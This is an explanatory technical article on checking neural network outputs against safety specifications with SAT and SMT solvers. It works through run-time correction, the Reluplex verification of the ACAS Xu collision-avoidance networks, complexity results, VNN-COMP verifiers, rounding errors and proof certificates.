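# Checking at run time whether a neural network has a safe output: satisfiability solving over output specifications

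## The question a solver answers about a network's output

A neural network is a function that computes one list of numbers from another. The input, x, might be five sensor readings or the pixels of a photograph. The network computes the output vector, y = f(x), through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training on examples sets the weights, which are the constants in this chain. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its output vector contains one score per class (the logits), and the system usually acts on the class with the highest score.

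Good results on test examples don't show what a network will do on untested inputs. When a wrong output could cause harm, engineers can write a separate specification of which outputs are acceptable. This specification, Φ, is a set of rules of the form "if P(x), then Q(y)", where P is a precondition on the input x and Q is a postcondition on the output y. For example, a rule might say "if an obstacle is closer than two metres, the score for 'stop' must exceed the score for 'continue'". The notation Φ(x, y) means that output y obeys every rule at input x. A rule whose precondition is false at x places no constraint on y.

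In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) use this form for classifiers. They point out that experts' rules often specify what a classifier must not do but not what it should do. An output can therefore obey every rule and still be wrong, so the network has to learn from training whatever the rules leave open.

Formal verification tries to prove, before deployment, that the network obeys the specification Φ on every input in a stated range. A run-time check instead tests each output while the system is in use. If an output breaks a rule, a solver can decide whether any acceptable output exists for that input. The system then either substitutes an acceptable output (correction) or gives no output (abstention, written ⊥).

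### What a solver returns

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. A SAT solver determines which is the case for formulas whose variables are either true or false. Given "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)", it returns "satisfiable" and the only assignment that works, in which a and b are both true. Adding the clause "(not a or not b)" rules out that assignment, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

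Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting it into the formula. "Unsatisfiable" means that the solver has ruled out every possible assignment, usually in large groups, which is a much stronger result than an incomplete search that found nothing. Some solvers also write out a proof of unsatisfiability that a separate program can check. A solver that runs out of time returns neither result, so a system that calls one at run time needs a policy for that case.

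Output vectors contain real numbers, and true/false variables alone do not capture the meaning of a condition such as "y1 > y0". Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle formulas with such conditions. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe the "lazy" design, which combines a SAT solver with one or more theory solvers, each handling one domain such as arithmetic. For example, given the formula "y1 > y0 and y0 > y1", the SAT solver first treats the two comparisons as unrelated true/false variables and assigns true to both. The theory solver finds this assignment inconsistent, because two numbers cannot each exceed the other, and returns a new clause that forbids the combination. No assignment satisfies the formula with this clause added, so the SAT solver returns "unsatisfiable".

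### Four questions with different quantifiers

The same specification leads to four questions, which differ in what is fixed and what is unknown. In the table, ∃y means "there is an output y such that" and ∀x means "for every input x".

| Check | Formula | When engineers ask it | What a yes guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Φ(x, f(x)) | During use, on each input | This output obeys every rule |
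| Existence | ∃y Φ(x, y) | During use, after an output fails | An allowed output exists for this input |
| Consistency | ∀x ∃y Φ(x, y) | Before deployment, on the rules alone | The system never has to abstain for want of an allowed output |
| Formal verification | ∀x Φ(x, f(x)) | Before deployment, on the trained network | The network never breaks a rule in the stated range |

If formal verification succeeds, f(x) is an allowed output for every x, so the specification is consistent. Consistency implies existence at any particular input. Neither converse holds, and a specification can be consistent even if the network constantly violates it.

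Consistency matters most where abstaining is not a real option. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) runs a check of this type offline for robot controllers, because an "unsatisfiable" result mid-manoeuvre would leave the robot with no safe action to take. When a system's outputs change its later inputs, the property must hold at every step and is called realizability.

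### One example through all four

A network with one input and two outputs is enough to show how the answers come apart. Let x range over [0, 1] and let f(x) = (0.6, x), so that y0 is always 0.6 and y1 repeats the input. The specification has two rules, adapted from an example by Leino and colleagues:

- Rule A: if x ≥ 0.5, then y1 > y0.
- Rule B: if x ≤ 0.5, then y0 > y1.

At x = 0.7, the output is (0.6, 0.7). Only rule A applies, and 0.7 exceeds 0.6, so the output complies. The system uses it unchanged and does not need a solver.

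At x = 0.55 the output is (0.6, 0.55), which breaks rule A. The existence check now tests whether any pair of numbers has y1 > y0. Infinitely many do, including (0.55, 0.6), which swaps the two scores. The check does not determine which allowed output to use, so that choice is a separate design decision.

At x = 0.5 both preconditions hold, so an allowed output would need both y1 > y0 and y0 > y1, which is the unsatisfiable formula from above. The network's output, (0.6, 0.5), obeys rule B but breaks rule A. Since no output can obey both rules, the system has to abstain. The conflict is entirely in the rules, so a better network would not remove it.

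That one point makes the specification fail the consistency check. Random testing would very probably miss it, but a solver that treats x as an unknown finds it by solving "x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0.5", which gives x = 0.5. Changing rule B to "if x < 0.5" repairs the specification, so that every input has an allowed output.

Formal verification still fails after this repair. For inputs from 0.5 upwards, rule A requires x > 0.6, so the network breaks it on the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.6. Any point in that interval, 0.55 for instance, is a counterexample. (At 0.6 itself the two scores tie, and swapping them does not help. Leino and colleagues assume that ties do not occur, and suggest a small perturbation of the scores where they do.)

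Retraining cannot make an ordinary network pass with the repaired rules. The difference y1 − y0 would have to be negative for every x below 0.5 and positive at 0.5, but standard networks compute continuous functions, which cannot jump like this. Adding a correction step after the network makes a jump possible, so the combined system can obey the rules. If the engineers instead leave a gap by limiting rule B to x ≤ 0.4, a network with f(x) = (0.45, x) passes all four checks.

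### Which checks depend on the size of the network

By the time the system runs the existence check, it knows x. Each precondition is then simply true or false, and what remains is a formula about y. At x = 0.55 that formula is "y1 > y0". The constant 0.6, the toy network's only trained number, appears nowhere in it. The same holds for a network with a billion weights: the solver sees the rules and one unknown per output. For rules about the order of the scores, Leino and colleagues bound the worst-case cost of their solver and correction step by a quantity proportional to

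log(m) · p₁p₂⋯pₖ + m log(m),

where m is the number of outputs, k the number of rules and pᵢ the number of alternatives in the postcondition of rule i. (The bound counts a matrix operation as a single step.) The network does have to run once to produce f(x), but the system would pay that price without any check.

In formal verification, x and every intermediate value inside the network are unknown. Verifiers describe how each value depends on the ones before it by writing the network out as constraints, neuron by neuron, so the formula grows with the network. The non-linear steps cause a more serious difficulty. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so each ReLU is either active or inactive. Fifty ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, about a quadrillion.

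A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study the search for an input that meets one set of linear conditions and whose output meets another. A search for a counterexample has this form. Sälzer and Lange repair gaps in earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete. The earlier argument used the input as the certificate without showing that its number of digits stays manageable. They instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the certificate. Once the pattern is known,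 the remaining constraints are all linear, and a program can solve them in polynomial time. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

Most other ways of simplifying the network don't make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) with one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the "for every input" form is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. (In coNP, "no" answers have certificates that can be checked quickly. Here, the certificate is a counterexample.) Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the problem is NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four neurons.

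For shallow networks and one special architecture, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when every other aspect of the problem stays fixed. In the hard one-layer cases, something else must therefore grow, such as the number of inputs. Running time grows with network size in general, but some families of networks are much easier to verify than others. In practice, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that state-of-the-art verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, while anything beyond a few million remains a challenge.

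The consistency check, like the existence check, doesn't use the network's weights. It fails exactly when some group of rules has conflicting postconditions and a single input can meet all their preconditions. A program can check the groups one by one, but k rules have up to 2ᵏ groups. Mixing "for every" with "there exists" can make a problem computationally hard even in simple languages. Rydval (2024), in *Identifying Tractable Quantified Temporal Constraints within Ord-Horn*, studies formulas that mix the two over a family of order constraints and finds that each problem he considers is either solvable in polynomial time or coNP-hard.

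### How hard the common rule languages are

The time needed for the existence check depends on the language of the rules, not the size of the network. The easiest useful language to check consists of orderings joined by "and", such as "y0 < y1 and y1 < y2". These rules can be represented as a graph with a node for each score and an arrow from the larger score to the smaller in every comparison. The rules are satisfiable exactly when the arrows form no cycle. Adding "y2 < y0" to the example creates a cycle, so no scores can satisfy all three comparisons. Topological sorting, a standard method for listing the nodes in an order that respects the arrows, checks for cycles in time proportional to the total number of scores and comparisons.

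Ordering constraints that contain "or" can be harder to solve, though some remain easy. In *Variations on an Ordering Theme with Constraints*, Guttmann and Maucher consider all 64 ways of constraining the relative order of three items and determine how hard it is to satisfy many such constraints at once. Symmetry reduces the 64 to 13 distinct problems, of which six are easy and seven are NP-complete. An extended form of topological sorting solves one of the easy problems, "c < a or c < b", in linear time. The problem "a < b < c or c < b < a", which requires b to be between the other two, is NP-complete.

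Two easy restrictions can also combine into a hard one. "c < a or c < b" keeps c from being the highest of the three, and "c > a or c > b" keeps it from being the lowest. Each is easy by itself, but together they force c into the middle, which is the NP-complete restriction. An engineer therefore cannot judge how hard a specification is by looking at its rules one at a time. *A Complexity Dichotomy for Temporal Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2024) restates a theorem that every finite language of order relations over the rational numbers is either polynomial or NP-complete.

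Linear inequalities behave in much the same way. They can limit the values themselves, as in "2y0 + y1 ≤ 3", and a list of them joined by "and" is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* (Bodirsky, Jonsson and von Oertzen, 2012) attributes much of this ease to the convexity of the region that the inequalities permit, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the region. Adding a rule such as "y0 ≠ y1" removes at most one point from the line between two allowed points, and the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. The paper proves that the problem becomes NP-hard if a new type of constraint removes infinitely many points from a line between two allowed rational points.

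Rules that allow "or" can encode any SAT problem. Suppose they confine each output to [0, 1] and require it to be at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Each output can then represent a true-or-false variable, with low values for false and high values for true, and each clause of the SAT problem becomes an inequality. For example, "a or b or not c" becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 0.8. If all three parts are false, each term is at most 0.2, so the sum is at most 0.6. If any part is true, setting false variables to 0 and true ones to 1 makes the sum at least 1. Like the set of outputs these rules allow, the ReLU's graph is not convex, because it bends at zero and a straight line between points on either side of the bend leaves the graph.

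Once a language permits arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not", the existence check is NP-complete, whether the basic statements are true/false labels, orderings or linear inequalities. These results describe how running time grows in the worst case, and many real specifications are small. Five scores, for example, have only 120 strict orderings, so a program could try them all. Leino and colleagues expect hard ordering constraints to be rare in practice. The risk of a slow check is greater for systems with hundreds of outputs and many interacting rules.

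### What every guarantee assumes

All four checks assume that the specification is correct. Suppose the right threshold in the toy example was 0.6, but somebody wrote 0.5. The original network's output at x = 0.55 would then be correct, and the correction would replace it with a wrong one. The solver cannot detect this error because it checks outputs only against the written rules.

The checks also treat the number the system received as the true value of x. If a sensor reports 0.45 when the true value is 0.55, the checks apply rule B instead of rule A and accept the output (0.6, 0.45), even though its ordering is wrong for the true value. This assumption weakens formal verification just as much, since a proof about every possible reading does not make any particular reading accurate.

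Formal verification usually also assumes that the network computes the same values on the machine as in the proof. Most proofs treat the values as exact real numbers, whereas hardware rounds after each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a non-linear step whose output never decreases as its input grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and a slightly smaller number for an input a few millionths larger. They report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. A compliance check avoids this problem because it examines the numbers that the hardware computed, although its own code still has to be correct.

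## Proving properties of a network before use: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has been a standard test case for formal verification since 2017. It tracks an intruder (another aircraft nearby) and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. The original design stores the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern that it needed too much memory for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained a set of 45 small neural networks, which take up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier for such networks and tried to prove ten properties of the prototype networks.

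The networks are continuous functions, so they also produce scores at inputs between the table's entries. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which leaves infinitely many inputs untested.

### The networks and their ten properties

Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance ρ to the intruder, the intruder's direction θ and heading ψ (both angles measured from the aircraft's own heading), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, with about 13,000 weights in total.

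The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse of the usual convention for classifiers. A rule against clear-of-conflict therefore requires that the clear-of-conflict score is not the lowest.

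The table lists the ten properties with the results from 2017. The hours cover only the queries that finished.

| | Situation | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict scores at most 1500 | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | Clear-of-conflict is not the worst advisory | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
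| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Clear-of-conflict is not the best advisory | Proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Clear-of-conflict is not the best advisory | Proved on 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is best | Proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear-of-conflict is best | Proved on 1 | 50 |
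| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn is best | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear-of-conflict or weak left is best | Violated on 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is best | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear-of-conflict is best | Proved on 1 | 5.5 |

### One property as a solver query

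Property 3 has the following precondition, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. The two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second. Katz and colleagues checked the property on every network except three, which cover cases where the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

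To prove the property for every input in this box, the verifier searches the box for a counterexample. The query has three parts:

1. **The precondition**, unchanged.
2. **The negated postcondition.** The property requires some other advisory to score lower than clear-of-conflict. Its negation is that clear-of-conflict scores less than or equal to each of the other four, which is four linear inequalities joined by "and".
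3. **The network.** Each hidden unit gets two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after. A linear equation defines b as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and the ReLU condition is f = max(0, b). With the five outputs, this comes to 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU conditions.

If the query is satisfiable, the assignment contains an input inside the box for which clear-of-conflict scores lowest, which violates the property. If the query is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, so the property holds throughout the box. In the run-time existence check, by contrast, a satisfiable result means that an acceptable output is available.

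Some properties have negations that contain "or". Property 5 requires strong right to score lowest, so its negation is that at least one of the other four advisories scores as low or lower. A verifier can split this negation into four queries, one per advisory, and must find all four unsatisfiable to prove the property.

### How Reluplex handles the ReLUs

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

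An ordinary SMT solver must express each ReLU as a choice: either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. In the worst case it tries all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays these choices as long as it can.

It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations in which every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Simplex gives each variable a trial value. When a value is out of bounds, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If no other variable can move in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds, the system has no solution.

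Reluplex adds a second kind of repair. It lets a pair (b, f) temporarily break the condition f = max(0, b), then corrects one of the two values. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
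|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is "satisfiable", with x = 0.5. Only the fourth step is a ReLU repair. The others are ordinary simplex steps, and the search never had to choose in advance whether a ReLU was active. (In the full algorithm, each equation has an extra variable that measures its error, and simplex brings that variable back to zero.)

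Fixing one pair can break another, so the repairs may not end. Once Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. In each case, that ReLU is a linear equation. A solution to either case answers the query, but Reluplex must rule out both to conclude that the query is unsatisfiable. Each case may need further splits, and k levels of splitting can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

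Two techniques keep this number down. The first is to tighten bounds during the search. Suppose the toy query allowed x only between 0 and 0.4. Then b₁ cannot be negative and b₂ cannot be positive, so the first ReLU acts as f₁ = b₁ and the second always gives zero. The output is therefore at most 0.4, and the solver can rule out 0.5 without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the others.

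The second technique, conflict analysis, looks for the cause of a contradiction. If the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

### What Reluplex found in 2017

The queries that finished took about 244 hours in total. All 45 networks are the same size, yet property 4 took about five minutes per network and property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Much of the difference comes from the precondition. Property 3 covers a small box of inputs in which many ReLUs cannot change state. Property 7, which timed out, allows every angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds. The easiest proofs tend to cover the fewest situations. The proof of property 3, for example, covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.

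Reluplex found a violation in 35 or 36 of the 45 networks. The paper gives no combined count, but 35 of the 36 networks tested on property 2 violated it, and the one network that violated property 8 was also among those 36. Reluplex found no violation in the other nine networks, whose previous advisory was clear-of-conflict, but it timed out on property 7 for one of them and on property 1 for four networks that the paper does not identify.

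The networks were better than these numbers suggest. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than the designers wanted. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network, which changes the weights and so requires new proofs. Leino and colleagues instead correct such outputs at run time.

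Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that no small change to an input changes the advisory. They took five inputs to one network and allowed each coordinate to change by up to δ, for five values of δ. Of the 25 resulting queries, 19 ended in a proof of robustness and six in a counterexample. For one input, the largest safe δ lay between 0.025 and 0.05. For another, the proof at δ = 0.1 took four hours.

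### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers now start by computing bounds instead of searching for an assignment. For example, suppose x in the toy network ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 and the property to prove is that y stays below 0.5.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 0.4, and y is at most 0.8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where f₁ and f₂ are both 0.4. That case cannot occur, since both depend on the same x and one of them is always zero.

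Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line

f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, which gives f₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.2 and f₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 0.4. This proves the property in one pass, without splitting on a ReLU.

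In deeper networks the errors in these lines add up, and the final bound may be inconclusive. The verifier then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into parts and computes new bounds for each. It can split the input range, or it can treat a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. In the toy example, splitting the range at x = 0 would let even the interval method succeed, because each half has only one active ReLU. The number of parts can grow exponentially, but computing the bounds is mostly matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors can do for many parts at once.

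The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way and also adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the tightest bound it can. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025. The paper adds a step that uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input range that cannot contain a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team claims that this step can cut total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

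Verifiers can also save work by reusing results from one branch in others. If a verifier shows that no counterexample exists with ReLU 3 active and ReLU 7 inactive, it can record this as a clause and skip every later branch with that combination. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, combines this kind of clause learning with bounds on the network's values. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that branches also share linear inequalities, provided that each comes with a proof that it holds everywhere. The paper proves that the method is sound and outlines how to test it on standard benchmarks.

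### VNN-COMP and the largest networks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The scored benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. ACAS Xu still accounts for 186 of them, with a combined limit of six hours, or an average of just under two minutes each. Reluplex took 50 hours to prove property 6 on one network.

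The largest network in the set is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the proofs are. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier has a much smaller input space to divide.

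Kaulen and colleagues describe two transformer image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers made them small because transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to verify. The designers also removed most images that a simple attack could break or a basic bound could verify, so the remaining instances are hard for networks this small. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in this set.

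Some tools can also handle larger networks and inputs by giving weaker guarantees. NNV, which ranked fifth in 2026, has a statistical mode for this that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

A proof can be wrong because the verifier rounds its calculations. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots (the simplex step that exchanges two variables) and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. The proofs in the ACAS Xu table are therefore very strong evidence but not mathematically certain.

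Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add the same terms in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers give guarantees about the wrong network, an idealised full-precision one instead of the one that runs.

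*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient search for images that expose false guarantees from complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time. Such floating-point error has been measured in the SoftSign function, whose computed output falls where it should rise. The danger is greatest when a property holds only narrowly. If the proof shows that two scores always differ by at least 0.1, an error of a millionth cannot reverse their order.

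VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of such borderline cases. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that met the specification only within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this meant one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed reference program. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers note that results in the closest cases can still depend on the software and hardware used to run the network.

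Sound arithmetic accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors. Whenever a calculation is inexact, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the true value. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs, but in their 2026 description they do not claim it for GPUs, which PyRAT uses for large networks. To cover the deployed network, the bounds must also allow for every rounding error that network can make. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks* suggests using quantized networks instead, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

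### Bugs and proof certificates

Verifiers are complex programs, and they have bugs. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, had a last-minute bug that made it return invalid counterexamples, and it finished last. The organisers can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network once on the reported input.

A false "unsatisfiable" is much harder to detect because it comes with no input to test. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. A tool then loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "unsatisfiable" from sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

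Testing can expose some of these faults. The tool ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values fall inside the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds means there is a bug, but passing the test does not prove the bounds are right.

A proof certificate lets a second, much simpler program check the result. For linear constraints, the certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers. The checker multiplies each inequality by its number and adds them up. If the variables cancel and leave an impossible statement, the constraints have no solution. Take the toy query with x between 0 and 0.4, where the output equals the input. Three of its constraints are

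x ≤ 0.4, −y ≤ −0.5, y − x ≤ 0.

With a multiplier of 1 for each, the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.1. The result, 0 ≤ −0.1, is false, so the query is unsatisfiable. In general, for constraints Av ≤ b, the checker confirms that the multipliers λ satisfy λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Gokavarapu uses fractions for all these numbers, so the check involves no rounding.

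If the verifier has split the problem, the full proof needs a certificate for each final case and a check that the cases cover every possibility. Such proofs can be large. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for property 1 alone. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as future work.

A certificate removes the need to trust the solver's search, but it covers only the equations the verifier generated. If the verifier parsed the network or the property incorrectly, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old property format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers. The equations also describe exact arithmetic, so a certificate does not rule out rounding errors in the deployed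 network. This is one reason to keep a run-time check even on a verified network.

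## How a self-correcting layer finds a safe ordering of the outputs

Leino and colleagues correct a network's outputs at run time by adding a layer after its last one, without changing the trained weights. The new layer receives the input x and the output vector y = f(x). If y satisfies the specification, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it reorders the scores to satisfy the specification, or returns ⊥ if no order would. They call the original network and the added layer together a self-correcting network.

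### Rules about the order of the scores

The layer handles rules that Leino and colleagues call safe-ordering constraints. Like the earlier examples, these have the form "if P(x), then Q(y)". P must be decidable, meaning that a program can always work out whether it holds for a given x. Q may contain only comparisons between two scores, such as y0 < y1, joined by "and" and "or". If there are no ties, "not" is unnecessary, because the negation of y0 < y1 is y1 < y0.

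The layer evaluates P at one known input, so P can involve any arithmetic, or even call another program, as long as the calculation always finishes. Property 6 of ACAS Xu, for example, covers two separate ranges of angle. A verifier has to search both ranges for a counterexample, while the layer only makes a few more comparisons.

The restriction on Q matters more, but nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties meet it. The advisories are numbered 0 (clear-of-conflict), 1 (weak left), 2 (weak right), 3 (strong left) and 4 (strong right). Leino and colleagues reverse the original convention, so the network now selects the advisory with the highest score.

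| Properties | Requirement | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clear-of-conflict is not worst | y0 > y1 or y0 > y2 or y0 > y3 or y0 > y4 |
| 3, 4 | Clear-of-conflict is not best | y0 < y1 or y0 < y2 or y0 < y3 or y0 < y4 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One named advisory is best | Its score exceeds each of the other four |
| 7 | No strong turn is best | y3 is below some other score, and so is y4 |
| 8 | Clear-of-conflict or weak left is best | y0 exceeds each of the other four, or y1 does |

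Property 1 is the exception because it caps the clear-of-conflict score at 1500, comparing a score with a constant instead of with another score. If all five scores were above 1500, every ordering of them would break property 1, so reordering could not repair the output. For the same reason, the layer cannot enforce margins ("strong left must win by at least 10") or minimum probabilities.

Rules that compare the network's outputs at two different inputs don't fit either. Katz and colleagues describe one such rule, global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to produce similar scores. To check it, they encode two copies of the network. Local robustness at a single known point does fit, since an engineer can write it as "if x is within δ of this point, class 3 must be best". For general input-output rules, another option is to build the guarantee into the model during training,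 as Francobaldi and Lombardi set out to do in *SMLE*.

The nine order properties never conflict on the networks for which Katz and colleagues define them, because no two of their preconditions hold at once. For example, properties 2, 3, 4 and 8 apply to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Property 2 requires the intruder to fly at 60 feet per second or less, and property 8 requires 600 or more. The intruder is almost directly ahead in properties 3 and 4, but behind in property 8. Properties 3 and 4 differ in the intruder's heading, and both cover much shorter distances than property 2. Because at most one property is active at a time and each can be satisfied by itself, the layer never has to abstain on ACAS Xu. Other specifications can have several active properties that interact, and the layer then has to search for an order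 that satisfies all of them.

### Safety, forewarning and transparency

Let F(x) be the class that the original network ranks first, and let F^Φ(x) be the class that the self-correcting network ranks first. Leino and colleagues prove that their layer meets these requirements:

- **Safety:** if any allowed output exists at x, the layer's output is allowed.
- **Forewarning:** the layer returns ⊥ exactly when no allowed output exists at x.
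- **Transparency:** if some allowed output ranks F(x) first, then F^Φ(x) = F(x).

Forewarning requires the layer to abstain, by returning ⊥, if and only if the rules conflict. A layer that always returned ⊥ would never break a rule, but it would fail this requirement.

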